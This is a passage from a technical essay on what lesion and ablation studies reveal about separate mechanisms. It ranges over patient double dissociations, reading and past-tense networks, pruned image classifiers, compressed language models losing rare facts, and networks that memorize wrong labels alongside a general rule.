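Patient cases provide some support, most clearly in reading. Bullinaria cites two. One patient, KT, read every regular word and every invented word correctly but only 47% of irregular words. Another, WB, read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest invented ones. The evidence from past tenses is less consistent. *Mental Time Travel and Time Reference Difficulties in Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2022 review, notes that researchers have not systematically observed the predicted double dissociation between regular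 and irregular verbs.

Trouble with irregular verbs often accompanies a loss of word meaning, for example in Alzheimer's disease and in semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and things are. *Origins of Dissociations in the English Past Tense* (2021) points to patients who have only one of these problems as evidence against the idea that irregular forms depend on meaning. It suggests that the problems often occur together because a speaker can't work out a verb's meaning or its irregular past tense from its sound. Each has to be learned separately, and the brain may store such arbitrary information in neighbouring places.

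A single network can show both deficits that Pinker and Ullman's account predicts. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained a past-tense network that got every verb right when intact. In one version, they removed 80% of the connections before training, and the network learned 75% of the regular verbs but only 22% of the irregular verbs. In another, they kept all the connections but hid the regular ending from the network 60% of the time, to imitate a child who has trouble hearing it. That network got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of irregular verbs right.

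However, only the first version involves a lesion. The second changes what the network could learn, so it does not show that damaging a trained network can destroy a rule and spare its exceptions. The reading evidence is also a problem for the connectionist side, because Bullinaria reports that damaged single-route reading networks reproduce KT's pattern, including the habit of pronouncing irregular words as if they were regular, but cannot reproduce WB's.

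Neither account applies directly to language models. Evolution may have built separate systems into the brain. A transformer, however, starts with random weights and the same design in every layer, so any separation between rules and memory must come from training.

### What pruned image classifiers get wrong

The first large-scale evidence came from networks that recognize photographs. In the 2019 paper *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks at each of several levels of sparsity to distinguish the effect of pruning from ordinary variation between training runs.

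| Sparsity | Accuracy | Classes that changed significantly relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

At 90% sparsity, overall accuracy had fallen by only four points, but 637 classes had gained or lost accuracy relative to the average, and the losses were much larger than the gains.

Hooker and colleagues also looked for images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks'. At 90% sparsity, this was true of about 10% of the test images. These images were already hard for unpruned networks, which classified 39.81% of them correctly, compared with 76.75% of all test images. Eighty-five people examined a sample and judged that 43.55% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with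 8.9% of the others. Affected images were also more likely to show several objects (59.15% against 39.53%) or to have a wrong or inadequate label (20.05% against 8.90%). In a separate collection of celebrity faces, images with rare attributes were disproportionately affected.

This agrees with the connectionist prediction that atypical items suffer first, but much of what the people noticed was ambiguity rather than rarity. An image that could reasonably have two labels is close to the boundary between them, so almost any change to a network might change the label it gives. The networks also lost their weights gradually during training and could adjust to the losses. The results are therefore closer to a comparison of what large and small networks learn than to a measurement of what a trained network loses.

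### Frequency effects in language models

Two studies from 2026 tested whether damaged language models lose rare facts first, and their results appear to disagree. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. They tested the models on PopQA, a set of factual questions, which they grouped by the popularity of each question's subject. The models answered far more questions correctly about popular subjects than about obscure ones, both when intact and under mild compression. But they retained a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure subjects. With methods that delete a fixed number of weights from each small group, retention on obscure subjects was 22.7 to 39.5 percentage points higher than overall retention. The pattern was less consistent on a second dataset.

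Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, found the opposite when they counted how often each fact's answer appeared in Dolma, a public collection of training text with 2.6 trillion tokens. They damaged eight models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise, zeroing weights, silencing MLP units and removing layers. The others were Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ, which rounds weights. They included only facts that the intact model knew, and measured each fact's survival as its average accuracy over all the damaged versions of the model.

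Facts with common answers survived better. For capital cities, the rank correlation between survival and how often the country and its capital occurred together had a median of 0.42 across the eight models. For science questions, the correlation between survival and the frequency of the answer was 0.38. The correlation was 0.08 when the model only had to look up a code given in the prompt, so frequency mattered for recalling an answer but hardly at all for copying one.

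The two results are compatible if a fact's survival depends on how common its answer is, not on how common its subject is. The frequency of the capital's name predicted survival even with the frequency of the country's name held constant (correlations of 0.48 to 0.70), while the country's frequency predicted almost nothing once the capital's was held constant. Wu and colleagues sorted their questions by subject, but an obscure subject can have a common answer, as when a little-known person was born in London. They also did not limit the comparison to facts that the intact model knew. If a damaged model falls back on common answers, some of its guesses about obscure subjects will be right, and a few lucky guesses substantially raise retention in a group that began with few correct answers. Wang and Bagci did find that errors favored common answers. When a damaged model named the wrong capital,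 that capital was more common than the correct one in 62 to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Patients with semantic dementia make similar errors, and so do Bullinaria's damaged reading networks when they give irregular words a regular pronunciation.

The frequency effect appeared under all seven kinds of damage. Even random damage hit facts with rare answers hardest, which reduces the concern about bias in how SparseGPT and Wanda chose weights in Jin and colleagues' study.

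Wang and Bagci also compared whole tasks, with the formula

retention = exp(−n · h)

where h is the strength of the damage, the same for every task, and n is the fragility of the task. Two curves of this form never cross. Fitted separately to each model and type of damage, the formula explained between 70 and 95% of the variation. Reversals like those in Bullinaria's networks must therefore be fairly small or uncommon among the 16 short-answer tasks. It worked less well for long answers. Across four tasks that included step-by-step reasoning and writing code, only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their place in the order, and multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning.

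Among the short tasks, different kinds of facts failed at different points. The capitals of well-known countries were among the last to fail, while general-knowledge exam questions failed earlier than the average task. Addition became more fragile with each extra number to be added. The best predictor of the order in which tasks failed was the intact model's margin, meaning how much more probable it rated the right answer than the most probable wrong one. This margin is close to the distance from the threshold in Bullinaria's networks. It predicted the order better than the intact model's accuracy did in six of the seven models compared. Across tasks, fragility fell with roughly the square of the margin, so a task with twice the margin was about a quarter as fragile.

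For single facts, the margin barely predicted survival under compression, with a correlation of 0.09 to 0.13. The frequency of the answer was a better predictor, at 0.23 to 0.37, and the best, at 0.58 to 0.71, was whether the same fact had survived random damage. How easily a fact is lost must therefore also depend on some lasting property of the fact, besides how common its answer is and how confidently the intact model gives it. The number of weights that support the fact is an obvious candidate, but Wang and Bagci did not measure it.

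## The view that patterns of loss do not reveal separate mechanisms

Bullinaria and Chater's small network had no separate parts for its rule and its exceptions, but it could lose either one, depending on which unit they removed. Some researchers conclude from results like this that, although damage impairs some abilities before others, the pattern does not show whether those abilities depend on separate mechanisms. They reject an inference that neuropsychologists have made since the 1950s. Concluding from an ablation curve that a language model has separate systems for memory and reasoning is a weaker version of that inference.

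### The classical argument

In 1955, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber asked whether the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, are specifically responsible for telling things apart by sight. Damage there impairs this ability and can leave the ability to tell things apart by touch intact. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) recounts that Teuber thought this did not settle the question, because both abilities might depend on the same tissue and sight might be more vulnerable to damage. Karl Lashley had described a similar case in rats in 1930. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, anywhere in it, seriously disturbed the habit of running a complex maze, while the habit of running a simpler one survived the loss of as much as 50%.

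Teuber therefore looked for a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who had lost discrimination by touch but kept it by sight. Such a patient would rule out the explanation that one ability is just more fragile than the other, and the different sites of damage would suggest that each ability needs some tissue that the other does not. He called this pair of cases a double dissociation and described it as "what is needed for conclusive proof".

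Later neuropsychologists dropped the requirement about the site of damage and used double dissociations to infer separate parts of the mind, or modules. One patient, HM, could repeat six digits after brain surgery but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Psychologists of the 1960s could explain his case with a single route, in which information passes through short-term memory on its way to long-term memory. This did not explain another patient, KF, who could repeat only the first of two digits yet learned new material normally. If there were only one route, damage to short-term memory should have ruined long-term learning too, so psychologists moved towards models with a second route.

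According to Davies, inferring separate mechanisms from patterns of loss assumes that the mind consists of somewhat independent parts, that damage removes parts without adding or reorganizing any, and that all healthy people have the same parts. Ablation experiments can meet the last two assumptions better than any study of patients, because an experimenter can damage copies of one network and prevent them from learning afterwards. The dispute is about the first assumption.

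### Why scores must cross between lesions

A single system can still produce opposite patterns of loss when it is damaged by different amounts. In the illustrative model of the previous section, the widely supported answer was more likely to survive moderate deletion, and the narrowly supported one was more likely to survive heavy deletion. If these cases were two patients, a researcher would see opposite deficits, although the patients differed only in how much damage they had.

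The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice showed in 1988 how to rule this out. As Davies explains, the researcher must compare the patients on the same task, and patient A must do better than patient B on task 1 but worse on task 2. In the example above, the less damaged network does better on both tasks. As long as further damage never improves performance, damage to a single resource cannot produce the crossed pattern.

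A progressive ablation curve made with one kind of damage therefore cannot provide this evidence, however often its lines cross. Zhang and colleagues came close to providing it when they compressed a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model in two ways. Pruning half its weights harmed competition mathematics more than factual recall, while storing the weights in 3 bits harmed factual recall more. But the two compressed models did almost equally well on the factual questions, so their scores do not clearly cross.

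The condition that damage never helps can also fail. In Jin and colleagues' study, light pruning raised one of the scores.

### A reading network with two pathways

A crossed pattern of loss rules out a single resource, but it does not establish that each ability has its own module. The best-known counterexample is in Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), which analyses a network he had built with Shallice.

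Plaut and Shallice (1993) describe that network in detail in *Deep Dyslexia*. It was meant to explain how brain damage affects reading. One patient, PW, read 67% of concrete words correctly but only 13% of abstract ones. Another, CAV, read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones. He failed on "milk" and "tree" but could read "evidence" and "inferior". On the classical reasoning, these opposite patterns show that the brain handles concrete and abstract words in separate modules.

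Plaut and Shallice taught their network 40 words, in pairs that differed by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact" or "rope" and "role". One word in each pair was concrete and the other abstract. The researchers drew the words' meanings from a set of 98 features, such as "made of metal" and "relates to money". The concrete words had 18.2 features on average and the abstract words 4.7, because people can usually say more about a rope than about a role.

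The network reads a word in three steps:

1. The letters activate ten intermediate units, which activate features of meaning. This direct pathway gives a rough version of the meaning.
2. The features activate ten "clean-up" units, which send signals back to the features. The signals go round this loop several times and pull the rough version towards the exact meaning.
3. A second network turns the meaning into a pronunciation.

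Concrete words have many active features, so they send strong signals into the loop, and during training the network comes to rely on the loop to correct errors. Abstract words send weak signals and have to rely more on the direct pathway. In the trained network, most clean-up units were almost fully on or off for concrete words but tended to stay near the halfway point for abstract words.

Plaut and Shallice then removed random connections, with 50 lesions for each place and severity. These are some of the average scores:

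| Connections removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 20% of those from features to clean-up units | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| 70% of those from features to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

The top and bottom rows cross in the way Shallice required. Concrete words do better after the first lesion than after the last, and the reverse is true of abstract words. Yet the network uses both pathways for both types of word, and the opposite deficits arise because the two types rely on the pathways to different degrees. In the middle row, light damage to the clean-up connections affected both types equally, so the location of the damage was not enough by itself to produce the difference.

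Plaut and Shallice's test contradicted one part of the explanation. They had expected the meanings of abstract words to be better organized than those of concrete words before clean-up, since abstract words rely more on the direct pathway, but they found the opposite. The network was also small, and Bullinaria warns that small networks can produce false double dissociations, but a second network with a different architecture gave similar results.

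Bullinaria accepts the simulation but disputes what it shows. The two pathways contribute unequally to the two types of word, so he is not surprised that damaging them has opposite effects. He thinks the only remaining disagreement is whether to call the pathways modules. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's modules are innate, hard-wired and closed to outside information, while the psychologist Max Coltheart's need not have any of these properties. Bullinaria suggests that researchers describe their models without using the word.

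The disagreement matters for ablation. If two lesions of a language model had opposite effects on recitation and reasoning, then on Bullinaria's reading this would be evidence that the two abilities rely unequally on the damaged parts, but not that one part serves only memory. A developer who removed that part to delete memorized text should still expect some loss of reasoning.

Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tested whether the effect requires such an elaborate design. Their network connected letters directly to features of meaning, and those features to one another, with no intermediate or clean-up units. The researchers trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80% of either the letter-to-feature or the feature-to-feature connections.

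Damage to the connections among the features almost always harmed concrete words more. The network had therefore developed some specialization, which Malharin and colleagues call "partial modularity", without a separate clean-up layer. Damage to the connections from the letters usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies showed the opposite. Malharin and colleagues count this as a double dissociation from damage to a single set of connections. The dissociation is weak because they counted any difference between the two types of word, however small. They also measured how far the network's output was from the correct features, rather than how many words it got wrong.

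### Double dissociations by chance

When lesions of the same size in the same place have opposite effects, it may be because they happened to remove different connections. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that such chance differences alone can produce apparent double dissociations.

Juola and Plunkett's network had 130 input units, 200 hidden units and 160 output units. It learned the plurals of 2,280 nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs, all through the same connections. When intact, it got 99% of regular nouns, 97% of regular verbs, 90% of irregular verbs and 77% of irregular nouns right. Juola and Plunkett then lesioned the trained network 1,065 times, each time starting from the intact version and removing a different random 3% of the connections. They divided each lesioned network's score by the intact network's score to get raw retention.

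The amount of damage was always the same, but the losses varied widely. For each type of word, most lesions caused a moderate loss and a few caused almost none or a severe one, so the scores formed a skewed bell curve. The scores for different types of word were only partly correlated. Some lesions spared regular verbs and destroyed many irregular nouns, and others did the reverse. A researcher who saw only one lesion of each kind would find a double dissociation.

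Opposite patterns of loss can arise by chance, even between equally robust groups of words. Suppose there are two groups of 20 words, and every word has an 80% chance of surviving a lesion, independently of the others. Among 1,065 lesions, an average of about seven would spare at least 18 words in the first group and at most 12 in the second, and about seven would do the reverse.

When researchers report only the extreme cases, readers can't see the hundreds of ordinary ones and so can't tell that the extremes arose by chance. Juola and Plunkett think this happens with patients. Most people with head injuries have no striking pattern of symptoms, and neurologists write up the few who do. One remedy is the case series, which tests a whole set of patients so that readers can see how unusual each one is. The neuropsychologist Myrna Schwartz and a co-author recommend using it alongside studies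 of single patients.

Some dissociations arose by chance more easily than others. Few lesions, if any, severely damaged regular verbs while leaving irregular verbs almost intact, though there were milder cases of this pattern, which is one of the two at issue in the past-tense debate. Some of the clearest dissociations involved irregular nouns, but the intact network got only 20 of these right, so each one lost or saved changed retention by five percentage points.

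Juola and Plunkett point out that researchers can solve this problem in artificial networks by lesioning the same network repeatedly and reporting averages. Plaut and Shallice did this, so their main result holds despite the objection.

The objection does apply to researchers who try many ablations and report the most selective one. If they search through thousands of sets of attention heads for the one that harms arithmetic most and other abilities least, part of the chosen set's apparent selectivity will be due to luck. Repeating the ablation on the same questions will give the same result, so they need to test it on new questions of the same kind. In the calculation above, a lesion that destroyed eight of the 20 words in one group would still spare about 80% of new words of the same kind.

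### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2016), in *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers fully understand. They used a simulation of the 6502, the processor in a classic video game system, and treated the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its behaviors. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

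Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that removing any one of 1,565 transistors from a chip made no difference to the three games it ran, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. That game probably uses some elementary operation that the other two do not. The chip's design does not reserve any transistors for particular programs, according to Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, so classical reasoning would be wrong to conclude that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor and a Space Invaders transistor.

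The lesion result is correct, since the game cannot start without that transistor. But it is a mistake to name the transistor after that game, because the chip can run many more programs than the three games tested, and some of them probably need the same transistor. Researchers run the same risk when they label a set of attention heads "arithmetic heads" after testing only a few abilities.

Losing a single transistor can stop the chip completely, whereas many trained networks keep most of their abilities after losing 30% of their weights. Because the chip has so little redundancy, results from removing single transistors may not apply to progressive damage in a neural network.

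Chater (2003) gives an example from food allergies in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Almost the whole digestive system is shared between the two foods, and a small chemical difference produces the dissociation, which does not lead anyone to conclude that people digest them with separate systems.

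His other example is about back-ups. A teacher who writes on a blackboard and a worker who picks fruit both normally stand and use their right hand. If the right hand is injured, the teacher can't write, but the fruit picker can switch to the left. If the legs are injured, the worker can't pick fruit, but the teacher can write from a chair. The double dissociation comes entirely from what each person can do instead, even though both tasks normally use the same body parts. A network could show the same pattern if damage to a shared part left a substitute for only one task.

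### What would count as two mechanisms

Davies replies that these counterexamples refute a claim neuropsychologists rarely made. Scientific evidence does not logically entail the theory that explains it. A double dissociation supports separate modules if they explain it better than rival theories do. KF's case was a good reason to abandon the single chain of memory, though it did not prove any particular replacement.

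Chater partly agrees. He asks researchers to judge each case on its merits, and he thinks even a single dissociation can be strong evidence if a whole class of models cannot reproduce it. The patient who could read real words but not invented ones, for example, poses this problem for some connectionist models.

This reply is right about the logic, but researchers cannot say that separate mechanisms are the best explanation until they have worked out what a shared mechanism would do under the same damage. Plaut draws a similar conclusion and asks for specific assumptions about how a system computes, both when intact and when damaged.

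The two sides therefore want different evidence before they accept two mechanisms. The classical side accepts a crossed pattern with clear differences on both tasks as good evidence, and Davies argues that different sites of damage can strengthen it. Bullinaria would also want a network large enough that no single unit dominates, and items matched for frequency, regularity and similar properties. With such controls, his distributed networks produced only single dissociations, so a double dissociation found under the same controls would be evidence of some specialization. Juola and Plunkett would want the whole distribution of results, to know whether the reported cases are typical.

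Plaut and Shallice's reading network shows that even a reliable crossing does not prove the strongest claim, that each ability has its own mechanism. McClelland and Lupyan point out that the experimenter chooses the categories, and that items in one category may share another property that makes them depend more on one part of the system. In the reading network, that property was the number of features. "Memorized" and "general" are also categories chosen by the experimenter, and the items in them may differ in frequency, answer length or required precision.

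The strong claim would have better support if completely removing one part abolished one ability and left the other untouched, while completely removing a second part did the reverse. None of the lesions in the table came close to this, since each impaired performance on both types of word. Even with such a result, the experimenter would also have to measure how much the two abilities have in common, because Chater's example of prawns and peanuts shows that the specialized parts could be tiny and the rest of the system shared.

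Jonas and Kording recommend testing analysis methods on systems whose workings are already known. For memorization, that means testing them on networks in which the experimenter has decided which examples can only be memorized.

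## Tests on networks whose memorized examples are known

Researchers build such networks by giving some training examples random wrong answers, which a network can reproduce only from memory. If the network also answers new questions correctly, it must have learned the rule that produces the correct answers. Both abilities are tested with the same kind of question and the same answer format, so differences in the task can't explain why one ability fails before the other during ablation.

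Most of these experiments use either image classifiers or small networks that do arithmetic. The arithmetic networks are also useful because researchers have worked out how some of them compute the rule.

### How a small network learns to add

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, 100 + 20 is 7, because the count returns to 0 after 112. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, and a network can either memorize the answers it sees in training or learn a rule that also covers the rest.

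In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these sums. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late generalization "grokking". The paper's networks grokked only when training included some pressure towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

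By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to add by rotating around a circle:

1. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. The whole number k is the frequency.
2. Its attention heads and MLP combine the sines and cosines of the two numbers, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. This gives the angle for a + b.
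3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 if c is correct and is lower otherwise.
4. It adds up these scores over several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

One frequency is not enough to separate the right answer clearly from every wrong one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel when added. The trained network used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

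### Removing the algorithm, or everything else

Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform to rewrite the network's scores for all 12,769 sums as a combination of waves, then deleted chosen frequencies. Deleting any of the five frequencies raised the loss (the error that training reduces) sharply. Deleting any other frequency did no harm, and deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. They also removed from the MLP's output the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the five frequencies. This raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by rating all 113 answers equally likely.

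They then applied both kinds of ablation to copies of the network saved during training. The "restricted loss" is the loss with only the five frequencies left, and the "excluded loss" is the loss on the training sums with those five removed. A memorized table of sums should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect it. A low excluded loss is therefore a sign of memorization.

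For the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorizing. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose while the training loss stayed flat. The network was gradually switching to the rule, even for sums it had already memorized, but it still did badly on new sums. The loss on new sums dropped suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution.

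Ablation therefore detected the rule thousands of passes before the network's accuracy revealed it, and it separated two solutions that existed in one network at the same time. But this ablation was unusual. It deleted no weights or units, and the researchers could choose what to remove only because they already knew the algorithm.

The division is also less clear in other networks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that in modular subtraction, some frequencies outside the main set also matter, and that keeping only the main ones makes the loss significantly worse. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one-layer MLPs use every available frequency, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which also removed frequencies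 at random as a control, found that networks trained with two learning rules both relied on a small set of frequencies, although this reliance was spread more widely under one of the rules.

### Pruning away wrong sums

All the training sums in that experiment were correct, so the memorized solution and the rule gave the same answers to them. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) made the two conflict by replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on half of the possible sums on a 97-hour clock, which left it roughly 1,650 wrong sums to memorize. Without weight decay or similar measures, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the training answers, including the wrong ones, and new sums.

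Since the rule uses waves, Doshi and colleagues could score each neuron by how wave-like its weights are. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the sizes of the frequency components in a set of weights, the score is

inverse participation ratio = Σ xⱼ⁴ / (Σ xⱼ²)²

This score equals 1 if one component contains everything and 0.1 if ten components share it equally. The trained network's neurons fell into two clusters, one with high scores and one with low scores.

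The researchers then pruned one neuron at a time. When they started with the lowest scores, the network gradually stopped giving the wrong answers it had memorized but stayed accurate on new sums and on the correct training sums. When they started with the highest scores, it lost accuracy on new sums but still gave the memorized wrong answers. This double dissociation has clear differences on both tasks and comes much closer to showing separate mechanisms than the one in Plaut and Shallice's reading network. Doshi and colleagues conclude that the network has "distinct and independent sub-networks" for the two tasks.

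Pruning the high-scoring neurons also destroyed the network's accuracy on the correct training sums. The network had seen these sums many times but evidently used the rule to answer them. So a network does not necessarily memorize the answer to an example just because the example is in its training data.

With strong weight decay, the network did not memorize the wrong answers. Its training accuracy levelled off near 65%, and it gave the correct answers to the sums with wrong labels. Almost all the low-scoring neurons disappeared. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output during training, could also prevent memorization, but the low-scoring neurons remained and the network only reduced their output.

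### When the rule and the wrong answers share neurons

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found a less clear division in similar networks. They again used the clock with 113 hours, gave up to 80% of the training sums wrong answers, and trained networks of up to 4,097 neurons for 200,000 passes. The neurons used ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, whereas Doshi and colleagues' neurons squared their input.

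They compared two ways of extracting the rule. One keeps some neurons and discards the rest, ranking them either by Doshi and colleagues' score or by the largest effect each neuron can have on the output. The other keeps every neuron but removes part of its weights. It finds the strongest frequency in the neuron's outgoing weights, keeps that frequency in both the incoming and outgoing weights, and deletes all others.

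Filtering the weights recovered almost perfect accuracy on new sums, even in networks that were trained with 80% wrong answers and had poor accuracy before filtering. The deleted part of the weights, run as a separate network, still reproduced many of the wrong answers but did poorly on new sums. Selecting whole neurons helped much less, especially when there were many wrong answers. Filtering only the selected neurons worked less well than filtering the full network, so the discarded neurons must have contained part of the rule.

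In wide networks, the best group of neurons for the rule did not overlap with the smallest group that could still reproduce the wrong answers. The filtering result shows that two groups with no neurons in common can both carry some of the rule, so the lack of overlap does not establish that the network had two separate parts.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Liu and Lu's test was harder. Doshi and colleagues' network was already almost perfect on new sums, so pruning only had to leave the rule intact. In Liu and Lu's study, pruning had to recover a rule hidden by far more wrong answers. Both extraction methods also rely on extra information, since the filter requires knowing that the rule uses waves, and neuron selection requires a set of correct sums to decide how many neurons to keep.

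The filter also works, though imperfectly, on a transformer. When Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the last set of weights, accuracy on the wrong training answers fell from 100% to 36.8%, while accuracy on new sums rose from 76.8% to 87.8%. Accuracy on the correct training sums fell by only 1.9 points.

### Memorized answers that depend on the rule

Producing a memorized answer may even require the computation that implements the general rule. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers for 5% of the 40,000 training sums. By step 4,000, the network gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabeled sums, although its training data contained only wrong answers for them. It began to learn the wrong answers only after step 5,000.

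The finished network still calculated the true answer before replacing it with the memorized one. Du and colleagues converted the residual stream after each layer directly into a prediction for the first digit of the answer. At layer 2, this gave the true digit for about half of the memorized sums and the memorized digit for about 10%. At layer 3, it gave the true digit for close to 0% and the memorized digit for close to 100%.

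A second network answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require finding the mentor first. Recalling a memorized wrong answer doesn't logically require this step. But when the researchers removed the mentor's identity from an early layer's residual stream, the network became much less likely to give its memorized answers, though the effect on new questions was larger.

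In the two-step network, disabling any of the important attention heads harmed answers to new questions a lot and memorized answers only mildly, whereas memorized answers usually suffer more. In the addition network, the heads that read the leading digits of the two numbers mattered more for new sums, while those that read the second digits mattered more for memorized sums.

These heads show a double dissociation even though memorized answers and the rule share much of their computation. This is probably because the leading digits of the numbers being added nearly determine the first digit of the answer, while recognizing a particular addition problem requires more of the digits. The two abilities therefore rely unequally on the same inputs, as concrete and abstract words relied unequally on two pathways in Plaut and Shallice's network.

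Du and colleagues traced the wrong answers to small changes in MLP neurons. After the network memorized 3536 + 4028 = 6108, the activation of the most influential neuron for this sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18. The neuron's response to other sums stayed largely the same, so deleting it would also remove part of the addition rule. When the researchers instead restored the MLP activations from before memorization, the wrong answers mostly disappeared and accuracy on new sums returned to 100%.

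### Image classifiers trained on random labels

Nobody can write a formula for recognizing a dog, so researchers who study image classifiers cannot filter out the rule in this way. They delete units or replace layers instead.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, trained networks on handwritten digits and two collections of photographs after shuffling different fractions of the labels. They then progressively silenced units in each network, using ten different random orders. All the networks started with a training accuracy of almost 100%, but those trained on shuffled labels lost it after fewer units were silenced. How quickly accuracy fell did not always follow the fraction of shuffled labels exactly.

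The researchers' explanation resembles the capacity argument. A network that memorizes uses more of its capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to remove something it needs. The connectionist view predicts the same result, because images with random labels do not reinforce one another during training. The experiment compares different networks, so it does not show that a single network loses its memorized answers before its general ones.

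Morcos and colleagues also compared 200 networks that had all learned from the same correct labels. The five that did best on new images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst, so the pattern does not depend on wrong labels.

The other result concerns dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step. Networks trained on shuffled labels withstood losing about as many units as dropout had switched off in training, but failed soon after. Networks trained on correct labels withstood much greater losses, whatever the dropout rate. Training with dropout can therefore make memorized answers more robust, apparently by causing the network to store copies of them, but only up to about the level of damage used in training.

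### Few neurons, many layers

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, compared memorized and general answers within one network. They trained an image classifier on photographs in ten classes, 10% of them with wrong labels. Then, for one training image at a time, they removed channels, which are units that each detect one pattern anywhere in an image. At each step they removed the channel that mattered most for that image's label while mattering as little as possible for other images, and they stopped when the network changed its answer.

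Changing the network's prediction took an average of 5.1 channel removals for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. Fewer than ten removals were enough for more than 90% of the mislabelled images. Accuracy on the other training images was also about 10% higher after the removals for a mislabelled image than after those for a correctly labelled one. The removed channels were scattered over many layers, with a similar distribution for both kinds of image.

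These counts measure how easily removing channels changes an answer, not how many channels store it. If a photograph of a dog is labeled "ship", everything the network has learned about dogs works against the memorized answer. Removing a few channels that support "ship" may be enough to change the answer to "dog", even if many others still support "ship".

Another experiment by Maini and colleagues suggests that the information is spread out. They reset one layer to its random starting values and retrained only that layer, using only correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the retraining had not included those images. The remaining layers must have held enough information to reproduce those labels.

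The location of memorization in one network may not apply to another. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) found that networks that had perfectly memorized the same random labels gave substantially different answers on new images, so they had reached different solutions.

Maini and colleagues then tried to control where memorization happens. Their method, example-tied dropout, keeps one group of neurons active for every image and gives each image a few extra neurons that are active only when the network trains on it. After training, they switched off all the extra neurons.

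| Images | Correct labels, before → after | Wrong labels, before → after | New images, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in ten classes | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| House numbers | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The training method created this clean separation. Networks with ordinary dropout or fewer connections still memorized more than 99% of the wrong labels. Among the images that kept their original labels, most of those the network lost were unusual, ambiguous, or already mislabelled.

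Replacing several layers at once gives different results from resetting one. Gupta, Saha and Rai (2026), in *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, joined layers from a network trained on partly wrong labels to layers from one trained on correct labels. Using the clean network's early layers greatly reduced memorization and improved accuracy on new images. Using the noisy network's early layers with the clean network's deeper layers made perfect memorization impossible. They conclude that deeper layers contribute most to memorization. But replacing either end reduced it, so neither end seems to hold the wrong labels on its own. This is compatible with Maini and colleagues' result if several layers hold overlapping information, because a single layer could then be redundant when a whole block is not.

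### Generalization inside networks that memorize

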